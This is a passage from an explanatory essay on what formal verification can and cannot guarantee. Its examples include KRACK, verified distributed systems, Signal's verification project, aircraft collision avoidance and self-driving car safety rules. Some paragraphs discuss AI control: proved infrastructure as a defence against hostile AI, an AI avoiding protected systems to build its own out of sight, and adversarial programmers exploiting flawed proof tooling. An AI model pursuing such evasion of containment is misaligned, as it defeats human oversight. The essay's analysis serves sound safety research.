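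The encryption hides each packet under a mask computed from the key and a packet counter. Two packets hidden under the same mask reveal information about each other, so a device must never reuse a counter value with the same key. When a device received the third handshake message, it installed the key and reset its packet counter. Radio messages often get lost, so the standard let the router resend the third message. A device that received it twice installed the same key and reset the counter again, so it began reusing masks.

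Everything in the 2005 proof remained true, since the attacker did not learn the key and could not impersonate either side during the handshake. But the model had no step in which a device installs the key, so the requirement to install each key only once could not be stated in it. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green stresses how much definitions matter in formal analysis.

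The flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard, so a program that followed it correctly was vulnerable. Vericoding would not have helped, because an AI could have proved its code correct against a faulty specification. The flaw was worse on some Android and Linux devices because the standard suggested erasing the key from memory after installing it. When these devices installed the key a second time, they used a string of zeros.

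In *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, the formal verification company Galois defends the original proofs. It argues that a proof shows that one area is free of one kind of problem, so the next researcher knows to search elsewhere. This works only if people describe accurately what the proof covers, and Galois admits that researchers are tempted to write "we have proved this protocol secure" when they have proved something narrower.

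In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK, and the first argument that the repaired protocol meets its security claims. Had researchers built this model in 2005, they could have found the flaw before any attacker did. But by 2020 they knew that key installation mattered, which Vanhoef had discovered by rereading some familiar code and wondering what would happen if one function ran twice.

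### Bugs around verified code

KRACK involved a proof about a protocol on paper. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined running code with machine-checked proofs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. The researchers read the code, tested it under bad network conditions and found 16 bugs.

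| Where the bug was | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and so on | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A check tested a condition that was already certain to be true |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

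The lack of protocol bugs is remarkable because such protocols are hard to get right, the team searched for more than eight months, and mature systems without proofs have many bugs of this kind. But users need the whole system to work, and nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Most came from false statements in W, for example that the network never loses or duplicates a message. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three systems, had none of these bugs.

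The faults were mostly in a few hundred lines where verified code met everything else. This supports the advocates' view that written assumptions help people know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test those places, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The sample is small, so the exact proportions are weak evidence.

Researchers and IronFleet's developers disagreed about whether a gap in its specification was a bug. IronFleet's server ignored duplicate requests so that a repeated message could not, for example, add to a counter twice. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers agreed that the specification didn't cover duplicates but did not consider this a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had promised.

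The tool bugs are relevant to Tegmark and Omohundro's reliance on a small proof checker. In IronFleet, a separate tool ran the prover, read its output and decided whether to build the program. When the prover crashed, this tool misread the output and would accept any program, even one with a false assertion. A 300-line checker is much easier to trust than a prover, but somebody still has to write the software that acts on its result. Fonseca and colleagues note that such faults matter more if the programmer is an adversary.

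Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptographic software, contributed to the encryption that the private messaging app Signal added to protect against future quantum computers. In 2025, Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* described proofs that the company's part of the code never halts unexpectedly, computes what it should, and follows rules for using secrets that are meant to prevent leaks through timing.

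Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, then reported 13 vulnerabilities that verification had missed in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code. One of these arose because different versions of the code stored bytes in different orders, and it caused real decryption failures in Signal's new encryption. More broadly, Kobeissi complained that users could not easily tell which parts had proofs. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen acknowledged a bug in a substitute routine that its test machines had never run and another in an unverified wrapper, but maintained that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

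The dispute has since moved to the proofs themselves. *The Verification Facade* (2026), from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, counts 16 vulnerabilities across six projects, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms. An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, so a contradictory one has the same effect as a contradictory W. Kobeissi also reports that Cryspen's translation tool can distort a program while translating it into the language used for proofs, in which case the theorem is about a slightly different program.

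### The project to verify Signal

On 21 April 2026, Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops the Lean language, announced Signal Shot, a much larger effort to verify both Signal's protocol and the Rust code that implements it. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, Signal protects the messages of over 100 million people.

Much of the work is mathematical, and there the specifications are clear. Signal's encryption relies on arithmetic with remainders after division by the prime *p* = 2^255 − 19. These numbers are too big for a processor to handle in one piece, so on 64-bit machines a widely used Rust library stores each as five smaller ones, *a*₀ to *a*₄, with the value

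*a*₀ + 2^51 *a*₁ + 2^102 *a*₂ + 2^153 *a*₃ + 2^204 *a*₄.

A specification for multiplication can require that the output's value equal the product of the two input values, up to a multiple of *p*. This is the same idea as in the binary adder, and no expert would dispute it. Specifying the protocol takes more judgement, because somebody has to decide what the attacker can do and which steps to include, and the 2005 Wi-Fi model omitted a step.

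The project is at an early stage, and in June Lean FRO (2026) still described the whole of it as a "moonshot". In slides from April, Tegmark (2026) presented a map showing the verification status of each function in the arithmetic library, and a tool that lists every gap and axiom in a proof with the reason for it. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* also names the programs that a user of one version must trust, including the verifier and the Rust compiler. These disclosures partly answer Kobeissi's complaint.

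Even with a complete proof, messages would be private only if users had the right keys. As the security company Trail of Bits (2026) explains, the app gets from Signal's server a contact's public key, the number it uses to encrypt messages to that person. If somebody took over the server and substituted their own key, the encryption would still work correctly, but the wrong person could read the messages. Until recently, users could detect this only by comparing "safety numbers" with each contact. Signal now has an automatic check, and three auditors monitor it. Trail of Bits built one of them from scratch so that it would not share the others' mistakes.

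Signal thus monitors an assumption that it cannot prove, but it has no way to check whether users are messaging the people they intend to. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed a military strike in a Signal group to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist.

### What "valid credentials" leaves open

The rule that Tegmark and Omohundro called "quite easy" to specify, no access to a computer without valid credentials, might read:

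For every session that opens at time *t*, somebody has presented a credential that was on the valid list at time *t*.

That did not take long to write. But it is only a specification in Zave and Jackson's sense. The requirement is that only authorised people use the computer, and the computer sees credentials, not people. To get from one to the other, W must include something like "only authorised people can present valid credentials". Several common situations make that false, and others fall outside the sentence altogether:

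- A thief who has stolen or guessed a password passes the check.
- A user who forgets a password needs a new one without presenting the old one. If whatever the help desk issues counts as valid, security depends on whom the help desk believes.
- An employee leaves the company at noon, but nobody removes the account until five. At three the credential is still on the list, so the former employee can log in.
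- Somebody sits down at a computer that its owner left unlocked. No new session opens, so the specification does not apply.
- A malicious program that the owner has been tricked into running uses the owner's session. Whether it has "gained access" depends on whether the specification treats programs and people as the same user.
- Secrets leak through the timing of operations, or a burglar removes the disk. Data gets out, though nobody has logged in.

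Tegmark and Omohundro list password resets and moving an account to a new device among the things that need securing. Engineers can also choose assumptions that are easier to support. For example, a physical security key replaces the assumption "nobody else knows the password" with "nobody else has the key", and people tend to notice when a key is missing.

Many of the 948 Linux flaws would let a user gain powers without any credentials for them. Proving that the code meets a suitable specification would rule out all such flaws, including those nobody has found, and AI may soon make these proofs practical. They would cover only break-ins through faulty code, so the owner would still need locks, staff training and a careful help desk to prevent others.

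### Protecting a program and protecting everyone else

All these specifications concern how a system behaves when others attack it. AI safety also needs assurance that a system won't harm others. Andrew Dickson published a critique of formal verification as a route to AI safety, and Omohundro replied defending formal verification. A supporter of proof-carrying code then responded to Omohundro, sided with Dickson, and explained why a claim about harm to others is much harder to prove.

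The supporter expects that programmers will be able to prove that a program follows a complete description of its behaviour. Proving it secure isn't much harder, because an attack is just another input:

For every input *x*, the program's response to *x* is one that the specification allows.

Compare a claim about harm to others:

For every input *x* and every other system *Q* that the response can reach, the response does not damage *Q*.

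The second claim requires a description of every *Q* and a definition of damage to each. The supporter's example is an old version of MySQL, a common database program, running on the internet with an unknown bug that a series of ordinary requests might trigger. To prove that a new program never sends such a series, one would need the code of MySQL and of everything else the program could contact. Sound over-approximation doesn't help, because if every message might be harmful, only a program that sends nothing would pass. The supporter adds that the problem is much harder for biology, which has no source code to consult.

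seL4 may look like a counterexample, since its theorem limits what program A can do to program B. But the theorem limits only the changes that A makes directly. A may still send B a message, and if B has a bug, the message may trigger it. On the Little Bird, the engineers dealt with this at the receiving end, by having the mission software check the data that came from the camera's compartment.

The same approach can be applied generally. If the database had a proof that it handles every series of requests correctly, the programs that contact it could be verified without reference to its internals. This would replace one impossible proof about harm to others with many ordinary proofs, each about a single system's own behaviour.

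This is close to what Omohundro proposes. Another reader asked whether Omohundro hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro answered that the aim was to make infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. Engineers would model each system formally and prove that a specified class of adversaries could not, for example, extract its cryptographic keys. The engineers would design systems to be easy to verify, so it wouldn't matter that no method can verify every program. An untrusted AI could contribute designs, as long as each came with a proof.

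The results with seL4 and HACMS make this narrower aim believable, but achieving it would not show that the AI itself is safe, and it would protect only systems that somebody has rebuilt. Omohundro expects a dangerous period in which older systems remain exposed. The reader objected that a hostile AI could avoid protected infrastructure and build its own out of sight, and Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. Omohundro also wants society's institutions, which are not software, to resist manipulation.

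### Systems that nobody can specify

Rebuilding infrastructure this way requires specifications for it. Galois's *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that most systems have none, and that for many nobody could write a precise and coherent one. The successes of formal verification come from a small group of unusual systems, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels. Their specifications are mathematically simple and easy to reason about. They have a clear boundary between inside and outside, the people involved agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Cryptography often has a published standard as well. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes deriving specifications from such standards for code used in Windows.

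Neither a web browser nor the PDF file format has any of these advantages, even though PDF has a carefully maintained standard and billions of devices can open it. Users blame the reader program when a document won't open, so every reader repairs faulty files in its own way. Galois could not classify most of the files in a large collection of real PDFs as either good or bad. After several years of work for DARPA, it had a formal specification that didn't match what existing readers do or settle what they should do.

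Galois has had similar trouble with clients. When it asks whether a system should allow some unusual behaviour, they often reply that they have never thought about it. They may also say it doesn't matter when they learn that the system departs from its documents. Galois concludes that "Even Claude can't tell us what to want," so it predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck.

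The outlook is better for security, because a specification can cover one property and ignore the rest. Galois gives the example of the Rust compiler, which guarantees that a program written in the safe part of the language will not make memory errors, whatever the program is for. An engineer could prove the same of a browser without defining what a browser is. The HACMS engineers went further, specifying the compartment around the camera software and leaving the software itself unspecified. Such methods can contain a system that nobody understands, if the danger is that it escapes its compartment. They are less useful when the harm could come from what the system is supposed to do.

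Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, regards proof as one layer of defence among several, each with holes that the others may cover. A proof can remove the specification–implementation gap from one component, but attackers can still use the world–specification gap or a physical leak. Dougherty doubts that anyone can usefully specify human values or prove a large neural network correct. But stronger infrastructure could slow an AI that tried to take control, and people could require an AI to act only through code that it had proved to meet their specification.

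Omohundro wants to close the world–specification gap rather than rely on layers. He argues that known physics already describes everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models based on it. Critics in the same discussion replied that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids rather than deriving their models from fundamental physics. Engineers check these approximations by measurement and add safety margins for whatever they miss. Nobody has worked out from quantum theory alone how water freezes. The evidence so far supports Dougherty, since even the seL4 team knows that its model of the kernel's surroundings is incomplete, although those surroundings are mostly a processor that other engineers designed.

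## Aircraft collision avoidance: a safety rule for a physical system

Engineers have written "no aircraft collide" as a formula about distances and speeds, and have proved, under stated assumptions, that advice obeying the formula keeps two aircraft apart. They studied ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed TCAS, which large airliners already carry. Both are a last layer of protection for the final minute before a possible collision, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. The layers together work well. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970.

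### Advice from a table

When another aircraft becomes a serious threat, ACAS X issues an advisory to the pilot, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives only vertical advisories, while ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

TCAS relies on hand-written if-then rules. It issues many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and engineers find it hard to predict what a change to one rule will do. For ACAS X, they built a probabilistic model of encounters between aircraft, with a large penalty for a near mid-air collision and a small one for issuing an advisory. A computer then calculated a score for each advisory in a vast number of situations and stored the scores in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation in the table, interpolates between the nearest entries and, with some adjustments,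 issues the advisory with the best score. Because no person wrote the entries, engineers can't tell by reading them whether the advice is safe, as with a neural network.

A near mid-air collision is defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The other aircraft must therefore stay out of a zone around the pilot's own aircraft that is shaped like a hockey puck, 1,000 feet across and 200 feet high. Entering this zone is a cautious proxy for danger, since an aircraft can enter it without hitting anything.

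No system can keep the puck empty in every case. If two aircraft are flying straight at each other and are already too close to manoeuvre, no advice will help. A specification that engineers can hope to prove must therefore identify the situations in which a given piece of advice works.

### Deriving the safe region

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out those situations for ACAS Xa, with FAA funding and help from its developers. They assumed that both aircraft fly straight at constant speed when seen from above, and that the other aircraft, the intruder, also keeps a constant vertical speed. Only the pilot's own aircraft changes its rate of climb or descent. A change of coordinates then reduces the encounter to two aircraft meeting head-on in a vertical plane (with a narrower puck if they would have passed to one side).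 Three quantities describe it:

- *r*, the horizontal distance between the aircraft
- *h*, the intruder's height above the pilot's own aircraft
- *v*, the own aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder

If the aircraft approach each other at horizontal speed *c*, and the own aircraft has vertical acceleration *a*, the equations of motion are

*r*′ = −*c*, *h*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a*,

where the prime means "rate of change".

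The model also includes the pilot, who has up to five seconds to react, the same delay used in TCAS. The pilot must then accelerate vertically at *g*/4 or more, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. When an advisory strengthens an earlier one, the limits are three seconds and *g*/3.

Take an advisory to climb, and suppose first that the pilot reacts at once. The lowest path that still complies is to accelerate upwards at exactly *g*/4 and then hold the advised speed. Until the aircraft reaches that speed, its height above the starting point after *t* seconds, relative to the intruder, is

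*n*(*t*) = *vt* + (*g*/8)*t*²,

and after that *n*(*t*) rises in a straight line. A pilot who complies in any other way will be at least this high. An intruder below is therefore safe if it is more than 100 feet under this path whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally:

For every time *t* ≥ 0, either |*r* − *ct*| > 500 or *h* < *n*(*t*) − 100.

The situations that satisfy this condition form the advisory's safe region. The condition for advice to descend is the mirror image. To allow for a slow reaction, the researchers began the path with the pilot accelerating the wrong way, which is the worst case during the delay. This is a sound over-approximation of the pilot's behaviour.

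Jeannin and colleagues then proved that no near mid-air collision occurs at any future time if an encounter starts in the safe region of the current advisory and ACAS X switches only to advisories whose safe regions contain the situation at that moment. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They also proved that the condition above is equivalent to a longer formula that doesn't involve every future time, so a computer can check it with simple arithmetic.

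### Where the table's advice fell outside

The theorem applies to any system that follows the rule, but ACAS X was not built to follow it. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore checked the table's advice against the safe regions in all 648,591,384,375 situations in the then-current version. Assuming a three-second delay, they found that the advice failed the test in about 15.2 billion situations (2.3%) where another advisory would have passed. The remaining 97.7% were not all safe, because they include situations where no advisory passed.

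In one failure from the 2016 paper, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approach each other at 200 feet per second, so they pass after 20 seconds. The own aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second. The intruder starts 600 feet above it and is descending at 25 feet per second. The table's advice is "do not climb", and a pilot who obeys at once levels off after rising about 68 feet.

| | Own aircraft | Intruder | Vertical gap |
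|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 ft | 600 ft | 600 ft |
| After 20 seconds, without advice | 660 ft | 100 ft | 560 ft |
| After 20 seconds, obeying the advice | 68 ft | 100 ft | 32 ft |

The aircraft would have passed well clear of each other without the advice, but following it leads to a near mid-air collision unless a later advisory corrects it. The ACAS X developers had found the same behaviour in simulations and were already working on it. The comparison also revealed a similar case, which the team traced largely to inaccurate timing estimates in the table. The developers began improving those estimates.

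The developers regarded many of the other failures as false alarms. ACAS X often begins with mild advice to avoid disturbing the pilot, and strengthens it only if the danger grows. The safe region, however, is defined as if the pilot will follow each advisory forever. The first formal specification was therefore stricter than the developers wanted, which the researchers learned when they showed them the results.

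Jeannin and colleagues then defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it so, and proved a new theorem for this weaker condition. The number of failures fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one of these failures, both aircraft are descending and the table's advice is to maintain the descent. After that, even the strongest descent available can't prevent a near mid-air collision, but an initial advisory to climb would. Not every failure is dangerous, because the new condition still rejects some advice that would work.

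ACAS X is meant to prevent collisions and to limit unnecessary alerts, which can lead pilots to distrust the system. Both specifications cover only the first aim. The researchers discussed with the developers how to combine the two, for example by checking each advisory in flight and replacing it if it falls outside its safe region.

### Proving properties of the ACAS Xu networks

The table for ACAS Xu's horizontal advice took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for the certified computers on aircraft. Engineers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. They went from an explicit table to something much harder to check, which is the reverse of distilling a network into code. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Its inputs are the distance, two angles and two speeds, and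 its outputs are scores for five commands: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no action is needed.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for proving statements about such networks. Each network has 300 units that output either their input or zero, whichever is larger. A unit is therefore either on or off, and there are far too many on-off patterns to try them all. The method tries both options for a unit only when it can't avoid doing so. The researchers used it to test ten properties, including these:

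| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never outputs "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| With an intruder close by and approaching from the left, the output is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| With a distant and much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | False for 35 of 36 networks, but later judged acceptable |
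| With a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the output is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested, which disagreed with the table |

In 2017 these were impressive results for networks of this size, and the last one exposed a real error. Researchers still use the networks as a test case, for example in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026). But none of the ten properties refers to how an aircraft moves.

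A network could respond to an intruder directly ahead with "strong left" if the last command was "strong right", and with "strong right" otherwise. It would satisfy the first property in the table because it never outputs "clear of conflict", but the turns would cancel out and the aircraft would weave along its original course into the intruder. The property covers only the output at a single moment, but a collision depends on the sequence of commands and how the aircraft responds. To rule out collisions, researchers have to analyse the closed loop, in which each command changes the aircraft's position and the new position determines the next command.

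### Adding the aircraft's motion

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did this for the same 45 networks. They assumed the easiest conditions they could, with perfect sensors, an intruder flying straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every command instantly. They also rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before passing them to the networks, so that they had only a finite number of cases to check.

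They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups and traced each group backwards, one second at a time. At each step, they ran the networks on every possible earlier situation to see which would have produced the command that led to the collision. If any group traces back to two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin, the system is unsafe. If every group reaches a point where no possible earlier situations remain before getting that far back, the version with rounded inputs is safe.

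The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, produced the same collisions. In one case, the intruder approaches from behind and the own aircraft is already moving clear of its path, but the networks command a turn back into it. In another, the command switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the direction to the intruder passes from −180° to 180°. These angles are the same physical direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

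Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe when the system's own aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks could again cause a collision. Random testing would have been a poor substitute for proof because collisions were rare. When the two aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 collisions on average, and when their altitudes differed, most batches of that size contained none. These networks came from an early prototype, so the results do not show that ACAS Xu as later standardised is unsafe.

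Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) connected the two kinds of analysis in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They studied networks that give vertical advice and based their specification on the safe region that Jeannin and colleagues had derived. Whenever the situation is in that region, the network must give an advisory that the region allows. This specification again relates inputs to outputs, so a tool can check it without simulating any flight. It is still enough for safety in the closed loop because the earlier theorem accounts for the motion. If the aircraft are safe now, the permitted advice keeps them safe until the next decision, and this holds again at every later decision. The proof for the binary adder used the same kind of argument, one digit at a time.

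With the intruder in level flight, the networks passed in two of eight cases, when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend". In the other six, Teuber and colleagues found nearly 114,000 regions containing unsafe advice. In one example, the network switches from a climb advisory to a descend advisory while the pilot is following the first, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. When the intruder was climbing or descending, the networks failed in the first two cases too. The check excluded "clear of conflict" outputs, so a pass means only that the network's other advisories are safe.

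A newer approach guarantees that the output matches the original table by correcting the network's errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes running networks on every point of the tables for two simplified systems based on ACAS X. Wherever a network was wrong, the right answer was stored in a small extra table, which the aircraft's computer consults before the network. The best designs got at least 97% of the points right unaided, and with the extra table the output was correct at every point. For the horizontal system, the network and extra table together took almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

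"Correct" here means identical to the original table, which serves as the specification. The method ensures that the implementation matches the table at those points, but it would also reproduce any bad advice in the table, such as the "do not climb" in the example above.

### Why aircraft are a favourable case

Few safety requirements are this easy to formalise. Three changing quantities describe the encounter, and over a minute of straight flight they follow equations a physics student could solve. Regulators, designers and researchers use the same definition of a near mid-air collision. ACAS Xa has only 16 vertical advisories, each with a definite speed limit. The developers were available to explain which failures mattered to them. Even so, the first specification was too strict, and the proofs depend on assumptions that real encounters can violate.

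More mathematics can relax some of these assumptions. Jeannin and colleagues checked the points in the table but not the advice that ACAS X interpolates between them, and they left out encounters with several intruders. They also assumed that the intruder would not turn, change its vertical speed or have its own collision-avoidance system. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer point out that such severe restrictions limit what the earlier guarantees mean in practice. They treat the encounter as a game, so the proof has to cover both aircraft's choices.

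Sensors are harder to deal with. ACAS X receives the intruder's altitude as a rounded number, and its estimates of direction contain errors that persist over time. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS X allows for this by weighing several possible positions of the intruder, while the comparison with the safe regions assumed that the system knew the exact position. If engineers could bound the error, they could enlarge the puck by that amount and keep the proof. But a faulty sensor's error may exceed any such bound, and some gliders and other small aircraft carry no transponder to report their altitude.

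The pilot may also fail to comply. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had followed the controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was advising them to climb, and the other had followed their own TCAS advisory to descend. The assumption that a pilot will begin to comply within five seconds was false for the first crew, who had an apparently good reason to do the opposite. The international rules now make clear that pilots should follow the collision-avoidance system when a controller contradicts it, which makes the assumption more likely to hold.

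## Self-driving cars: a formula for not causing a crash

Aircraft usually stay miles apart, but cars routinely pass within a metre or two of each other. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, can do nothing to stop one of them from swerving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) use this situation to rule out the requirement that a car never be in a crash, since a car could meet it only by staying off the road. The three work at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They propose instead that a car must never cause a crash, a requirement that a moving car can meet. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns this requirement into formulas.

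They wanted a proof because test driving can't supply enough evidence. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing by test driving alone that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

### Deciding what counts as causing a crash

RSS takes its idea of cause from the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. Courts work out what is reasonable case by case, usually after an accident. A program needs the answer beforehand, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote down five rules and formalised each of them:

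1. Do not hit a car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way if somebody else fails to give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The formal versions contain many judgements about who should bear a risk. Under RSS, a car approaching a green light may continue at normal speed while a pedestrian waits at a red one. If the pedestrian steps out, the car must brake if it still has room to stop, but it is not responsible for hitting the pedestrian if it doesn't. RSS also lets a car drive as if no child will run out from behind a parked car. Most drivers do the same, and a car that allowed for a child behind every parked vehicle would hardly move. But a parent on that street might want a different rule, and mathematics can't settle that disagreement.

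Under RSS, a crash can happen that neither party caused. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car following it can't avoid hitting that vehicle. The following driver was entitled to assume that the car ahead would keep a safe distance from the stationary vehicle. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the crash. However, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users follow the rules, there are no collisions.

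### The safe following distance

The first rule leads to the best-known formula, which gives the minimum gap a car needs to stop without touching the one in front. The formula covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car keeps accelerating for a short response time, then brakes at a rate it can be sure of achieving.

A car that brakes at a steady rate *b* from speed *v* stops after *v*²/2*b*. Let *ρ* be the response time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration during it, *b*ᵣ the rear car's minimum assured braking and *b*_f the front car's hardest braking. If the speeds are *v*ᵣ and *v*_f, the safe distance is

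*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/2*b*ᵣ − *v*_f²/2*b*_f,

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the rear car's travel during its response, the third is its braking distance and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². If the rear car accelerates at its maximum of 3 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, it reaches 31.5 m/s before it starts to brake.

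| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 2 m/s² (slippery road) |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel during its response | 15.38 m | 15.38 m |
| Plus its braking distance | 124.03 m | 248.06 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Safe distance | 83.16 m | 207.19 m |

The same proof covers both columns, but changing one assumption about the brakes adds 124 metres to the required gap. The right-hand column also assumes that the front car still has good grip. If the front car could brake at only 4 m/s², a gap of about 151 metres would be enough, but the rear car would need some way to determine that.

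The proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. Once the cars reach the same speed, the gap can therefore only shrink until both have stopped, so checking the gap at the start and end is enough. The rest of the proof proceeds episode by episode, as the collision-avoidance proofs did. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond as described until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is unsafe. No episode ends in a collision, and after each one the car is ready for the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version of the proof, made with the same theorem prover as the ACAS X work, whose guarantee carries over to compiled code.

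Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the parameters. If the front car brakes harder than *b*_f, the proof no longer applies and the cars may crash. If *b*_f is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for rain, ice and snow.

### Friction, slopes and other people's brakes

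In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined what a car would have to know to use the formula. Their work was part of a project to check and improve RSS. Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for the project.

Koopman and colleagues first found a case the formula misses. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with the other values as before. The formula then gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would come to rest well behind the front one. But the rear car gains about 2.4 metres on the front car before its better brakes take effect, so if they start one metre apart, they collide before stopping. The original proof excluded this case by assuming that the rear car brakes less strongly, but an engineer who enters other numbers into the formula gets no warning. Koopman and colleagues added a correction for this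 case.

The physical problems are harder to correct. Braking depends on the grip between tyre and road, and a slope or a bend uses up some of that grip. The following car can't detect whether the car ahead has better tyres, and its own brakes may be worn, hot or wet. The front car may also brake on a cleared track through the snow while the one behind, slightly to the side, is on ice. If the front car hits a fallen boulder, it stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

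When both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the safe distance in the examples ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres, depending on how well each car can brake. A sound over-approximation would have to use a distance close to 727 metres, and nobody would accept a car that left that much space on a dry summer day.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions a car may meet into many small domains, such as "flat dry road" or "hill with patches of ice". Engineers would prove a safe distance for the worst case in each domain, and the car would estimate which domain it was in. It could use indirect evidence, such as switching to an icy domain before a bridge in near-freezing weather, or slowing to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street. They admit that this may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", which is close to Hatfield-Dodds's objection to formal verification in general. They answer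 that all the uncertainty is now about whether the car has chosen the right domain.

That is an improvement, because engineers can test how often a car recognises ice. But a car that mistakes the slippery road in the table for a dry one will leave 83 metres when it needs 207. Newer designs have the same weakness. *VLM-CASE* (2026) bases its assumed braking on the reported road surface and adds extra distance in poor visibility, so its guarantee depends on the report being accurate.

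### A standard for assumptions

The engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022 (IEEE, 2022). It gives a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that a self-driving car's safety model must take into account, such as how hard the car in front may brake. Jack Weast of Intel, one of Koopman's co-authors, led the working group. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), the project began with the more ambitious aim of creating a formal mathematical model of safe decision-making.

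The finished standard covers only assumptions about motion, and *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that it leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard does not prescribe how the car should behave or how to test whether it conforms, and does not guarantee that two conforming cars will be safe around each other. For example, one maker might assume that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s² while another maker's cars brake at 9. The RSS theorem about a collision-free road requires everybody to keep to the same limits.

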